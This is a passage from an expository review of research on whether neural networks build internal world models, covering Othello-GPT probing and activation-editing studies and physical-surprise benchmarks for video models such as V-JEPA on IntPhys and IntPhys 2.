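In new games, Othello-GPT's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorise, but Li and colleagues also tested directly whether memorisation explained the result. They trained another copy without games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was only 0.02 percent.

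### Reading the board and changing it

The researchers then trained a probe for each square to predict from the network's activations whether the square was empty, black or white. Probes that used a plain weighted sum of the activations were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than the rate of about 27 percent for a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer of their own were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time when applied to the network's best layer.

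The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that, in this experiment, a more powerful probe might work out the board by itself. The activations of the network with random weights also contain information about the moves, but the same powerful probes were wrong about 25 percent of the time when they used those activations. Othello-GPT must therefore have done at least part of the computation, although the probe could have done the last steps.

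Li and colleagues next edited the network's representation of the board. Nobody could make a comparable edit in the monkeys following the hidden ball. They chose one square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed. They did this in five layers, because later layers would otherwise bring back information from the unedited activations for earlier moves. The list of moves and the network's weights stayed the same.

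If the edited board had, say, eight legal moves, the researchers took the network's eight highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out, so each wrong choice counted as two errors. Measured against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Since errors come in pairs, the network must have got every move right in at least 94 percent of the 1,000 cases.

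In another 1,000 cases, the altered boards could not have arisen in any legal game, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned the right moves for these boards from its training games, so the result is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from the individual squares.

Li and colleagues also edited the squares one at a time to see which ones affected a move the network had predicted. The important squares were almost always those that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered as well. This makes sense, because experts choose their moves by looking at the whole board.

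### "Mine" and "theirs"

The plain probes had failed because the researchers had trained them to tell whether a disc was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but trained weighted-sum probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were right up to 99.6 percent of the time, while similar probes for black and white reached 75 percent.

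The difference comes from simple arithmetic. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc's colour c, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × t

A weighted sum can add m and t but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour even if the network stores both perfectly. It can still detect empty squares. About 53 percent of squares are empty, so a probe that detects them and guesses the colour of the rest would be right about 76 percent of the time, close to what the plain probes scored.

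Storing discs as "mine" and "theirs" also suits the task, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. Researchers should therefore be careful about treating a failed probe as evidence that a network lacks some information, since the network may store it in terms that nobody has thought to look for.

The new probes also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a single direction to the activations in each layer, following the activation edit formula given earlier. Changing the owner of a disc reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

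High accuracy on the whole board could still hide a weakness. Discs often keep the colour they started with, so a network that only remembered who had played where would get many squares right. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a baseline board on which no disc ever changes colour, and measures how much of the remaining gap they close:

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92 percent of the gap, so the network must keep track of colour changes too. Nanda and colleagues had also found a direction for discs that had just changed colour. Removing that direction for one disc brought the network's predictions much closer to the moves that would be legal if the disc had not changed.

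These probes treat the board as 192 unrelated facts, three for each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for a representation organized more like a board. Their probe has one set of numbers for each square and another for each possible state of a square, and combines them by multiplication. It reached 99 percent accuracy with just over half as many adjustable numbers as the older probes, and the numbers for the squares reflected the board's rows and columns. The network's code therefore has a regular structure that a list of separate facts would not need. But edits based on the older probes worked about as well, even on several squares at once, so the edits don't show that the network uses this structure.

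In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### When a stored board counts as a world model

The formal criteria that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed make it possible to say more exactly what these experiments established. They treat a network as two steps, in which f₁ turns the input into activations and f₂ turns the activations into an output. The activations contain a world model if

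g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here w is the state of the world, in this case a game on a real board. The function α turns the game into a list of moves, g is a probe, and φ gives the position on the 64 squares. The equation means that looking at the game directly gives the same board as writing down the moves, feeding them to the network and applying the probe. Both g and φ have to be simple, because otherwise almost any network would qualify.

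Two further conditions rule out trivial cases. The model has to be *learned*, meaning that no equally simple function could compute the board directly from the input. It also has to be *emergent*, meaning that no simple function could compute the board from the output. This excludes, for example, a network trained to draw the board, which would obviously contain a model of it.

The colours of the discs pass both tests, but the empty squares don't. A square is occupied if its name appears in the list of moves, so a weighted sum can identify the empty squares without the network. No weighted sum can work out the colours, because they depend on the order of the moves and on which discs each move trapped. The board can't be worked out from the output either, because many different boards have the same legal moves.

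Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add a separate condition for whether the network uses the model. They call a model *causal* if its state predicts some aspect of the network's output, and the edits are good evidence for this. A causal model doesn't have to explain everything the network does. Their example is Othello-GPT, which they say probably combines a world model with unreliable heuristics.

The criteria leave out the effects of actions, so they cover the map but not the orrery in Andreas's comparison. This omission matters for Othello because its rules describe how each move changes the board. A program would store the current board and update it after every move, just as the intuitive physics engine applies Φ repeatedly.

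Othello-GPT can't update the board one move at a time. It is a transformer, the design behind most language models, in which each layer can draw on the activations for all earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that sequential updates would require as many layers as there are moves in a game, up to 60. This network has eight, so it has to work out many of the changes at the same time.

### A collection of local rules

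Researchers who examined how the network tracks the board found many small rules, each covering a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that becomes active when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the stored state of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is right if the move trapped the discs on B4 and C4, but wrong if it trapped discs only in another direction, so other units must sometimes correct it.

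Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. They tried to predict each unit's activation from the answers to a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. For 913 of the 2,048 units in the sixth of the network's eight layers, the answers accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in the unit's activation. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced units of this kind with the rules they had found, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the units instead.

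They also tested whether each rule does what it appears to do. A move may be legal because of discs along a diagonal or because of discs along a row. They switched off the units that detect one pattern, then compared moves that were legal because of that pattern with moves to the same square that were legal for a different reason. Outside the middle of the board, the probability of the move fell to less than 1 percent of its original value for 7.7 percent of the moves that depended on the pattern and 0.76 percent of the others. The rules are therefore specific, but the network usually had some other way to find the move. Singh and colleagues accept that their method misses part of the computation, including some circuits for changes of colour that don't follow simple rules.

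The order in which the network computes things also suggests shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did, although they had expected the network to complete the board first. This also happened when they required only the squares that mattered for those moves. Late in a game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler clues can be enough. Edits to positions in the second half of the game still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using the board.

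Some researchers describe a network like this as a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with one that has a coherent world model. The contrast is less sharp in this network than it sounds. Whether a move is legal depends on small patterns of discs, which an ordinary program would also check one line at a time. A network that checks every line at once needs a separate copy of the rule for each place on the board, so even a perfect solution would look like a large collection of local rules. Many of the network's rules also start from the stored board, so they are better evidence against a single, compact procedure for updating the board than against the existence of a stored board.

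Errors in unusual cases are a better way to detect heuristics. A player who has no legal move must pass. The lists of moves don't record passes, so the network has to infer them by combining the stored board position with the rules. It nearly always succeeds, but *How High Is 0.6?* reports that the network's predicted move was illegal in 1.33 percent of positions after a pass, about twenty times the overall rate of 0.06 percent.

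Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked more directly for the rules. The total probability that the network gave to illegal moves stayed low but rose during the game, reaching 7.1 percent by move 58. They also trained probes that could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of violation, such as playing on an occupied square. This is weaker evidence than being able to read the board from the activations, because the network's task was to predict legal moves, so legality is close to being part of its output. They left it to future work to edit the activations and test whether the network uses this information.

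The clearest evidence that a network can separate the board from the rules comes from networks trained on more than one game. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on mixtures of Othello and altered versions of it. In one version, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in an altered game almost as well as a probe trained on the altered game itself. Activations in the middle layers also represented which game was being played, and editing them could change which rules the network applied to an opening that was possible in both games.

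This resembles the seesaw model, in which one part can change while the others stay the same. But the networks were trained on millions of games under each set of rules, so they only had to switch between rules they had already learned. The experiment doesn't show that they could work out the consequences of a new rule.

What a network learns also depends on its training games. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work by Keyon Vafa and others on a network trained on championship games. When two openings led to the same board, the network could accept a move after one and reject it after the other. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games didn't have these problems. Li and colleagues had also found a less accurate board in their championship network, with an error rate of at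 least 9.4 percent. But that network had learned from only about 112,000 games, so the difference may come from the number of games as well as the way experts play.

### Random labels for boards

We might expect a network that has learned the board to use the board when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, so all lists of moves leading to the same board had the same label. They fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled examples and recorded its answers for other lists. They repeated this 100 times, each time starting from the original network with new random labels.

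A board that isn't among the examples has no correct answer that the network could work out. The researchers therefore looked at which lists of moves tended to receive the same answer as each other. They used two scores:

respecting states = P(same answer, given the same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same answer, given different states)

The scores are easier to understand with a simpler task, in which someone starts on the first of five squares in a line and can move left, move right or stay put. "Right" and "right, left, right" both end on the second square, while "right, right" ends on the third. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a network ten times, and the network gives "right" and "right, left, right" the same answer after eight of them. Its score for respecting states on this pair is 0.8 out of 1.

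Suppose a network gives "right" and "right, right" different answers three times out of ten. Its score for distinguishing states is then 0.3. A perfect learner would score about 0.5 here, because two squares with random labels share a label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network.

A network needs to do well on both scores. If it used only the last move, it would treat all three lists alike, so it would respect states perfectly but not distinguish them at all. If it counted the moves to the right, it would separate "right" from "right, left, right", which end on the same square, and group "right, left, right" with "right, right", which end on different squares.

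For Othello, the researchers used 210 ten-move openings that all led to the same board in different orders, and the shorter lists of moves contained in them. They chose these because two random games almost never reach the same board unless they contain the same moves, so a network tested on random games could have scored well just by recognising the same set of moves. They tested a transformer and four other designs, which carry an internal state from one move to the next. "Untrained" networks started the fine-tuning with random weights, while "trained" ones had first learned to predict moves.

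| Network | Respecting, untrained | Respecting, trained | Distinguishing, untrained | Distinguishing, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Learning to predict moves made four of the five networks more consistent about lists of moves that led to the same board, but it made all five worse at distinguishing different boards. A network that gave the same answer more often would show the same pattern, so the scores are weak evidence that training taught the networks to group lists by board. The transformer did not become more consistent and became much worse at distinguishing boards, even though its highest-ranked move was legal 99.9 percent of the time.

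The small number of examples can't easily explain the result. When the trained transformer was given 500 examples instead of 100, its score for distinguishing boards rose to 0.853, but its score for giving the same board the same answer fell to 0.578. A network that based its answers on the board should have no trouble doing the latter with any number of examples. Vafa and colleagues also applied a continuous version of the test to planetary orbits, where other researchers dispute what fine-tuning can measure.

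### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. In the line of five squares, the three in the middle all allow the same moves, so a network that only has to name a legal next move doesn't need to tell them apart. To test this in Othello, they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently had the same legal moves as the right ones.

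The random labels gave a similar result. The trained transformer scored 0.458 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 at distinguishing boards with different ones. The other four networks showed the same difference. Shared legal moves therefore explain only some of the confusion between boards, since the networks were far from perfect even when the legal moves differed.

This helps reconcile the fine-tuning results with the edits. Researchers have to edit a disc that affects which moves are legal, because otherwise there would be no change to look for. The edits therefore show that the network uses the discs that matter for its next prediction, but they can't show that it uses the others. The probes read nearly every square accurately, but a probe can detect information that plays no part in the task.

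The two kinds of experiment also used different networks. Vafa and colleagues trained their own, including a transformer with 12 layers instead of eight, and tested them by fine-tuning rather than by editing a stored board. Many networks trained on random Othello games contain a readable board, so theirs probably did too, but running both tests on the same network would make the comparison stronger.

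A network with a perfect internal board could still do badly on random labels, because its activations also contain other information, such as which discs have just changed colour. Two lists of moves can end on the same board but differ in their last move and the discs it turned. With only 100 examples, fine-tuning might link a label to the last move instead of the board. The network would then give different answers for the same board, although a probe could still read that board correctly.

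Random labels also make the board less useful than it would be in most tasks. Two boards that differ by one disc have similar activations, so a network tends to give them similar answers. This would help if the task were to determine which player had more discs, but with random labels the correct answers for the two boards are unrelated, and similar answers count as a failure to distinguish them.

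Vafa and colleagues also tested more natural questions, and learning to predict moves clearly helped with these. After fine-tuning, the trained transformer could tell which colour had more discs 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for the untrained one. When judging whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, they scored 96.5 and 85.5 percent. Both questions depend on adding up the contents of individual squares, which is easy when each square is stored separately. The network may therefore use its board to learn a new task when the answer is a simple combination of squares, and rely on something else when it isn't. Confirming this would require editing a disc after the fine-tuning and checking whether the network's count changed.

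## Whether video models are surprised by impossible events

In Othello, the hidden state is the board, which a short program can compute exactly. Ordinary videos come with no record of what is behind a sofa or how heavy a ball is, so researchers who study networks trained on video have often started with a behavioural test. They borrowed it from psychologists who study infants too young to answer questions.

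### From looking times to prediction errors

In the *violation of expectation* method, psychologists show an infant two similar scenes, one of which breaks a physical principle, and measure how long the infant looks at each. In one experiment, an object passed behind one screen and came out from behind a second without appearing in the gap between them. Infants aged two and a half months looked at this longer than at an object that crossed the gap. Psychologists infer from such results that infants expect objects to move along continuous paths. But infants may also look longer at something because they prefer its appearance, so experimenters usually let them get used to the display first.

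A network has no looking time, but if it predicts video, researchers can measure its errors. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, calculate the error at time t as

S(t) = |P(t) − F(t)|

The network predicts the next few frames of a video from the frames before them. Researchers then add up the absolute differences between the prediction and what the video actually shows, comparing either pixel values or *features*, the activations that a network produces when it processes the frames. They call the total "surprise", although it is only a measure of error. They usually average it over a clip, and count the network as right if the average is higher for an impossible clip than for a matching possible one. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

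The possible and impossible clips have to match because some scenes are harder to predict than others, whether or not they are possible. Many benchmarks therefore use sets of four clips. For example, in clip A a ball rolls behind a screen, and the screen drops to reveal the ball. In clip B there is no ball, and the screen drops to reveal nothing. Swapping the second halves gives two impossible clips, one in which the ball vanishes and one in which it appears from nowhere, so the possible pair and the impossible pair contain exactly the same images.

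This defeats any method that judges the two halves separately. Say that it gives the first halves scores of a and b, and the second halves scores of a′ and b′. Its totals are

possible clips: (a + a′) + (b + b′)

impossible clips: (a + b′) + (b + a′)

The totals are always equal. If the method is right about the clips that begin with a ball, it will be wrong about those that begin without one. A network can score above 50 percent only by relating what happens after the screen drops to what happened before.

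### A system built around objects

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used sets like these to test PLATO, a system based on the idea that infants see a scene as a collection of separate objects. Its first part compresses each object in a frame into 16 numbers. The second keeps a memory for each object, computes how the objects affect one another, and predicts the numbers for the next frame. PLATO then turns its prediction back into a picture, and the surprise score is the pixel error between that picture and the actual frame.

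The researchers trained PLATO on 300,000 short computer-generated videos of objects rolling, falling and colliding. They tested it on 5,000 sets of four clips for each of five principles, showing events that were not in the training videos. They also built a comparison system that described the whole scene with a single list of 128 numbers, the same total as PLATO's eight object slots. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over five training runs.

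| Principle | PLATO | Without separate objects |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity (objects don't jump from place to place) | 89 | 71 |
| Inertia (objects don't change direction for no reason) | 73 | 69 |
| Solidity (objects don't pass through each other) | 72 | 50 |
| Persistence (objects don't vanish) | 68 | 51 |
| Unchangeableness (objects keep their shape and colour) | 66 | 49 |

Without separate objects, the system was reliably above chance only on continuity. Its score for inertia was almost as high, but varied too much between training runs to confirm that it was above chance.

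However, the researchers gave PLATO the outline of every object and matched the outlines from one frame to the next, so it did not have to discover objects itself. This supplied much of what an infant, or a network given only pixels, would have to work out, although it was not enough without training PLATO's predictor, since PLATO showed no effect before then. The researchers also noticed in earlier trials that representing objects separately helped less when the training videos closely resembled the test clips. The object structure may therefore have worked mainly as an inductive bias, steering PLATO towards rules that also held for new events.

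### Predicting features instead of pixels

Garrido and colleagues tested whether a network could detect impossible events without built-in representations of objects. Their network, V-JEPA, learned from ordinary videos with parts of the picture hidden. An encoder turns the visible parts into features, and a second component predicts the features of the hidden parts. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the full video to produce the correct features for comparison. Because V-JEPA doesn't have to predict pixels, its features can leave out unpredictable details such as the exact movement of leaves. For the test, the researchers hid everything after a certain frame and measured the error in the predicted features.

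They used two benchmarks of computer-generated clips, IntPhys and GRASP, and one of filmed clips, InfLevel-lab. V-JEPA chose the impossible clip in 98 percent of the IntPhys pairs, 66 percent of the GRASP pairs and 62 percent of the InfLevel-lab pairs. VideoMAEv2, which was trained in a similar way but predicts pixels, scored close to untrained networks on all three. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two multimodal language models, which take in video and answer in words. The researchers asked these two models which clip was impossible, so the comparison is less direct, and Gemini lost some points by declining to choose in 10 to 15 percent of cases.

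The scores for individual principles come from five smaller V-JEPA networks, which the researchers compared with 20 networks with random weights. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for each principle where training made a statistically significant difference.

| Benchmark and principle | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys: object permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys: continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
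| IntPhys: constant shape | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP: object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP: continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP: support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP: gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP: inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel-lab: object permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

Training did not clearly improve V-JEPA's results on constant colour, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab. V-JEPA therefore did best when an object vanished or changed, and worst when the outcome depended on how two objects interacted. It failed on the InfLevel-lab clips partly because they rely on an earlier scene that shows, for example, whether a container has a bottom, and V-JEPA can process only a few seconds of video at a time.

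The untrained networks are a control because they can't have learned any physics. Their scores of up to 58 percent on GRASP mean that some of its possible and impossible clips differ in ways that even a network with random weights can detect. GRASP matches its clips less carefully than IntPhys does because it was designed for people and models to judge one clip at a time.

The GRASP scores also depend on the settings. For each principle, Garrido and colleagues chose the number of visible frames that gave the best result. They report that using the same number for every principle made only a small difference. However, *Time-JEPA* (2026) gives the original V-JEPA a score of 50.7 percent on GRASP with two-sixteenths of each window visible. The two papers may have used different versions of the network, so it is unclear how much of the difference in scores comes from the settings.

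On the private IntPhys test set, the largest V-JEPA did better than people recruited online. For object permanence, it misjudged about 0.3 percent of pairs, while people misjudged about 12.5 percent. When the researchers used the same measure, average prediction error, to judge clips one at a time, the model's error rate rose to 38 percent. This happened because possible and impossible clips differ very little on that measure. In the public clips for object permanence, the average prediction error was about 0.57 for impossible clips and 0.56 for possible ones, and it varied by more than that from one possible clip to another. Comparing the two clips in each pair cancels out most of this variation. Using the highest prediction error in each clip instead of the average reduced the model's error rate for single clips to 19 percent, compared with 24 percent for people.

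Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can acquire intuitive physics without built-in "core knowledge", the basic systems for representing objects that some psychologists believe people are born with or develop very early. Their results show that a network can pass these tests without being told what an object is, which PLATO's results had left open. They are weaker evidence about infants. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video still got more than 70 percent of IntPhys pairs right for every principle, but its training repeated that video for the equivalent of 30 years of viewing.

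In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) trained a small V-JEPA on video from cameras worn by young children. After the equivalent of about 1,500 hours of viewing, the model was still near chance on the clips made for PLATO. It was smaller than the networks that did well and saw far less video, so this result doesn't show that children's everyday experience is unsuitable for learning physics.

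### Harder scenes in IntPhys 2

By 2025 the original IntPhys had become too easy for the best networks. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) replaced its predecessor's plain scenes with realistic ones made in a game engine. In every scene something goes out of view, often because the camera moves away and comes back. The main set contains 253 scenes with four clips each, covering permanence, constant properties, continuity and solidity. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick on it. The ball should change course if the brick is there and roll straight on if it isn't, so the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other.

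| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | not given | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | not given | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, and on the main set each model's figure is the best of several runs with different settings. V-JEPA and the other predictive networks chose between two clips, while people judged clips one at a time, which is harder. The human figures combine three people's votes on each clip. Bordes and colleagues list no human score for the original IntPhys, but Garrido and colleagues give human error rates on its pairs, ranging from 12.5 percent for object permanence to 30 percent for continuity.

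Cosmos, a video generator, did well on the original IntPhys, although Bordes and colleagues class it with the pixel-predicting methods. Predicting abstract features is therefore not the only way to pass that benchmark.

V-JEPA's fall from 98 to 54 percent doesn't prove that it had learned nothing about object permanence. Objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2, and these networks can process only a limited number of frames at once. A network that correctly predicts an object's return after a short gap may lose all trace of the object after a longer one, and then its error can't rise when the object fails to return. Memory is not the only problem, since differences too small for people to notice between three renderings of the same scene could change a multimodal model's answer.

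Scores for single networks had risen only slightly by June 2026. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) used four networks that had learned only from still images. They fed each video through a network frame by frame and measured how unevenly the network's features changed, for instance how sharply the direction of change turned between frames. The four networks scored between 58.8 and 61.7 percent on IntPhys 2, slightly above V-JEPA 2. Probes of video networks score in a similar range, roughly 55 to 68 percent, according to *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026).

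Combining the four image networks gave much higher scores. A majority vote reached 77.5 percent, and a rule that followed whichever network had the strongest signal reached 93.3 percent, close to people's 96.4. The second figure is hard to interpret. If the networks' mistakes were unrelated, at least one of the four would be right about 98 percent of the time:

1 − 0.412 × 0.395 × 0.389 × 0.383 ≈ 0.98

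A score of 93.3 percent would mean that the strongest signal nearly always came from a network that was right, even though each network is wrong about 40 percent of the time.

Internò and colleagues don't claim that their method represents physics. It would give a video the same score forwards and backwards, so it can't tell a falling ball from one that rises by itself. If such a method can come close to human scores on carefully matched clips, then doing well on them doesn't require modeling what happens. Matching ensures that the same images appear in possible and impossible clips, but their order has to differ, and an impossible order may also be less smooth.

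The multimodal models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores don't show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do. Meta's *Leaderboard* accepts new entries for the held-out set and keeps the answers private, so models are less likely to have seen them in training.

### What a larger error can mean

Surprise tests assume that if a network's predictions capture physical principles, its errors should be smaller on possible videos than on impossible ones, as *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains. But smaller errors on possible videos don't prove that the network's predictions capture those principles, since it may make larger errors on impossible videos for some other reason.

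Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found a clear case of this in V-JEPA 2. They made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform, which is possible only on the platform, or kept falling, which is possible only through the gap.

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, both over the gap, where stopping was impossible, and on the platform, where it was possible. A researcher who had tested only the gap would have concluded that the network was sensitive to the lack of support. A simple rule that moving things keep moving would also produce higher error in both settings, although the experiment doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 uses such a rule. When the researchers classified clips as impossible if the error exceeded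 a fixed threshold, they got 81 percent right over the gap and 27 percent on the platform. The videos all came from one simple template, so the result may not hold for more natural scenes.

In another control, Hristov and colleagues replaced all the frames in a short stretch of videos of colliding objects with copies of a single frame. This removed all motion from that stretch, but V-JEPA 2's error rose on average. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error, although it didn't change the physics.

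The same problem affects *LeWorldModel* (2026), which describes a small network that predicts the results of actions. The network's prediction error rose when objects jumped to random places, as it should if the network had learned that objects move continuously. Hristov and colleagues found that the error also rose when they gave the network the wrong action, so it does use actions to make its predictions. But changing an object's colour could also raise the error, by different amounts for different colours.

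A network can also give the right answer because of something elsewhere in the picture. Xu and Cai tested an early version of their child-video network on 150 pairs of clips. They marked where and when each violation became visible, then compared the error there with the error over the whole picture. The whole-picture error gave the right answer for 66 pairs, but in 19 of those the error at the violation gave the wrong answer. In another 24 pairs, only the error at the violation gave the right answer.

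This network performed no better than chance, so some disagreement was inevitable. The scores for better networks are more informative. Another V-JEPA, trained on children's video, scored about 80 percent on continuity when Xu and Cai used the whole picture, but only 54 percent when they used just the part containing the violation. The same change raised the score of a much larger V-JEPA, trained on two million videos, from 68 to 73 percent, which is better evidence that this network responded to the impossible event. Similarly, psychologists have found that infants' total looking time can hide a reaction that appears when researchers record which part of the scene the infants look at.

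### What the test doesn't ask for

Even a network that responds to the right event for the right reason may have only a rough model of the scene. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and a network predicts that it will come out much higher than it does. The network still passes the test if its error is larger when no ball comes out. It doesn't need to predict the path accurately, as a player does when catching the hidden ball with a paddle. It also doesn't need to represent the ball's mass, because vanishing is equally impossible for a heavy ball and a light one.

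Other benchmarks test these abilities more directly. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles*, Motamed (2026) describes one in which models continue a video, such as one showing a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ask models for numerical values of physical quantities, and find that the models often give plausible answers based on general knowledge instead of the video.

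Surprise tests also compare a network's predictions only with what happened, not with what would have happened if something in the scene had been different. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) gives a few examples of a more demanding test, in which researchers had a video model predict the image that would result from moving one object into another. When the heavier object moved, the model predicted that it would push the lighter one along. When the lighter object moved, the model predicted that it would come to rest against the heavier one. A network that could only detect impossible events could not make these predictions. But the model could be relying on how large the objects look, so these examples don't yet show that it represents mass.

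## How physical quantities are stored inside video models

Researchers have to read a network's activations to find out how it stores motion, because surprise tests can't show this. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines the activations of V-JEPA 2, which predicts features, and VideoMAE-v2, which predicts pixels.

Joseph and colleagues tested five predictions about how a network would store physical quantities if it worked like a physics engine. It would compute velocity first and derive acceleration from it. It would store velocity as horizontal and vertical coordinates, and use the same stored velocity for every task. It would need only a few numbers for each quantity, and would keep the numbers for each object in one place. The results went against all five predictions. Joseph and colleagues concluded that these networks spread physical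 information over many units, in a form suited to particular tasks, and that this favours heuristics over a physics engine.

### A jump a third of the way through

Both networks cut a video into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames. Every layer computes a list of activations for each patch. Joseph and colleagues studied the encoder, the part that turns a video into features. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all the patches and trained a weighted-sum probe to tell possible IntPhys clips from impossible ones.

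In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, the probes were right about 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy rose sharply to 85–95 percent. This happened in all three sizes of the network and for vanishing objects, changes of shape and broken paths. Accuracy was highest in the middle third and then declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller versions did not do so reliably.

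Joseph and colleagues call this region the "Physics Emergence Zone". To check whether probes improve at this depth on every task, they also trained probes to count objects, recognise things in photographs and classify everyday actions. None of these showed the jump, but probes trained to detect whether a video's frames were out of order did. The zone may therefore be where the network starts to combine information over time, and physics may be only one of the abilities that depend on this.

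Attention is the mechanism by which the network's computation for one patch draws on other patches. In the zone, some parts of this mechanism concentrate on patches close together in space and time. The researchers then blocked attention to nearby patches in these layers and measured what probes could still read. The table gives R² for direction of motion, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

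| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Objects in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Object recognition in photographs hardly suffered, so the damage was specific to tasks that involve time. Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence that direction and possibility depend on the same mechanism. But in the last two rows, blocking three time steps reduced judgements of possibility almost to chance and left direction mostly readable, while the combined block nearly destroyed direction and left some ability to judge possibility. The two kinds of information therefore depend on attention in different ways. Blocking three time steps is also a drastic change, because a clip has only eight, and a patch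 in the middle can then draw on just one of them.

### Speed, direction and acceleration

To study motion in more detail, the researchers made 392 short videos of a ball rolling in a straight line, seen from above, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting points for each combination. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from the zone onwards. An engine that stored two coordinates would have

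v_x = r cos θ and v_y = r sin θ

where r is the speed and θ is the direction. Both coordinates depend on direction, so speed should not be available long before them. The network seems to handle speed and direction separately instead.

This finding is about format, since speed r and direction θ contain the same information as the velocity components v_x and v_y, and a simulator could use either pair. Speed may come first simply because a faster ball changes more of the picture between frames, so a rough measure of total change would reveal its speed but not its direction.

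Acceleration was also readable from early layers, with no sign of an earlier stage at which the network computed velocity. Here the design of the videos is a problem. In the 280 videos of accelerating balls, every ball started at rest, and every video lasted T = 0.67 seconds. The average speed was therefore

average speed = ½ × a × T ≈ 0.33 × a

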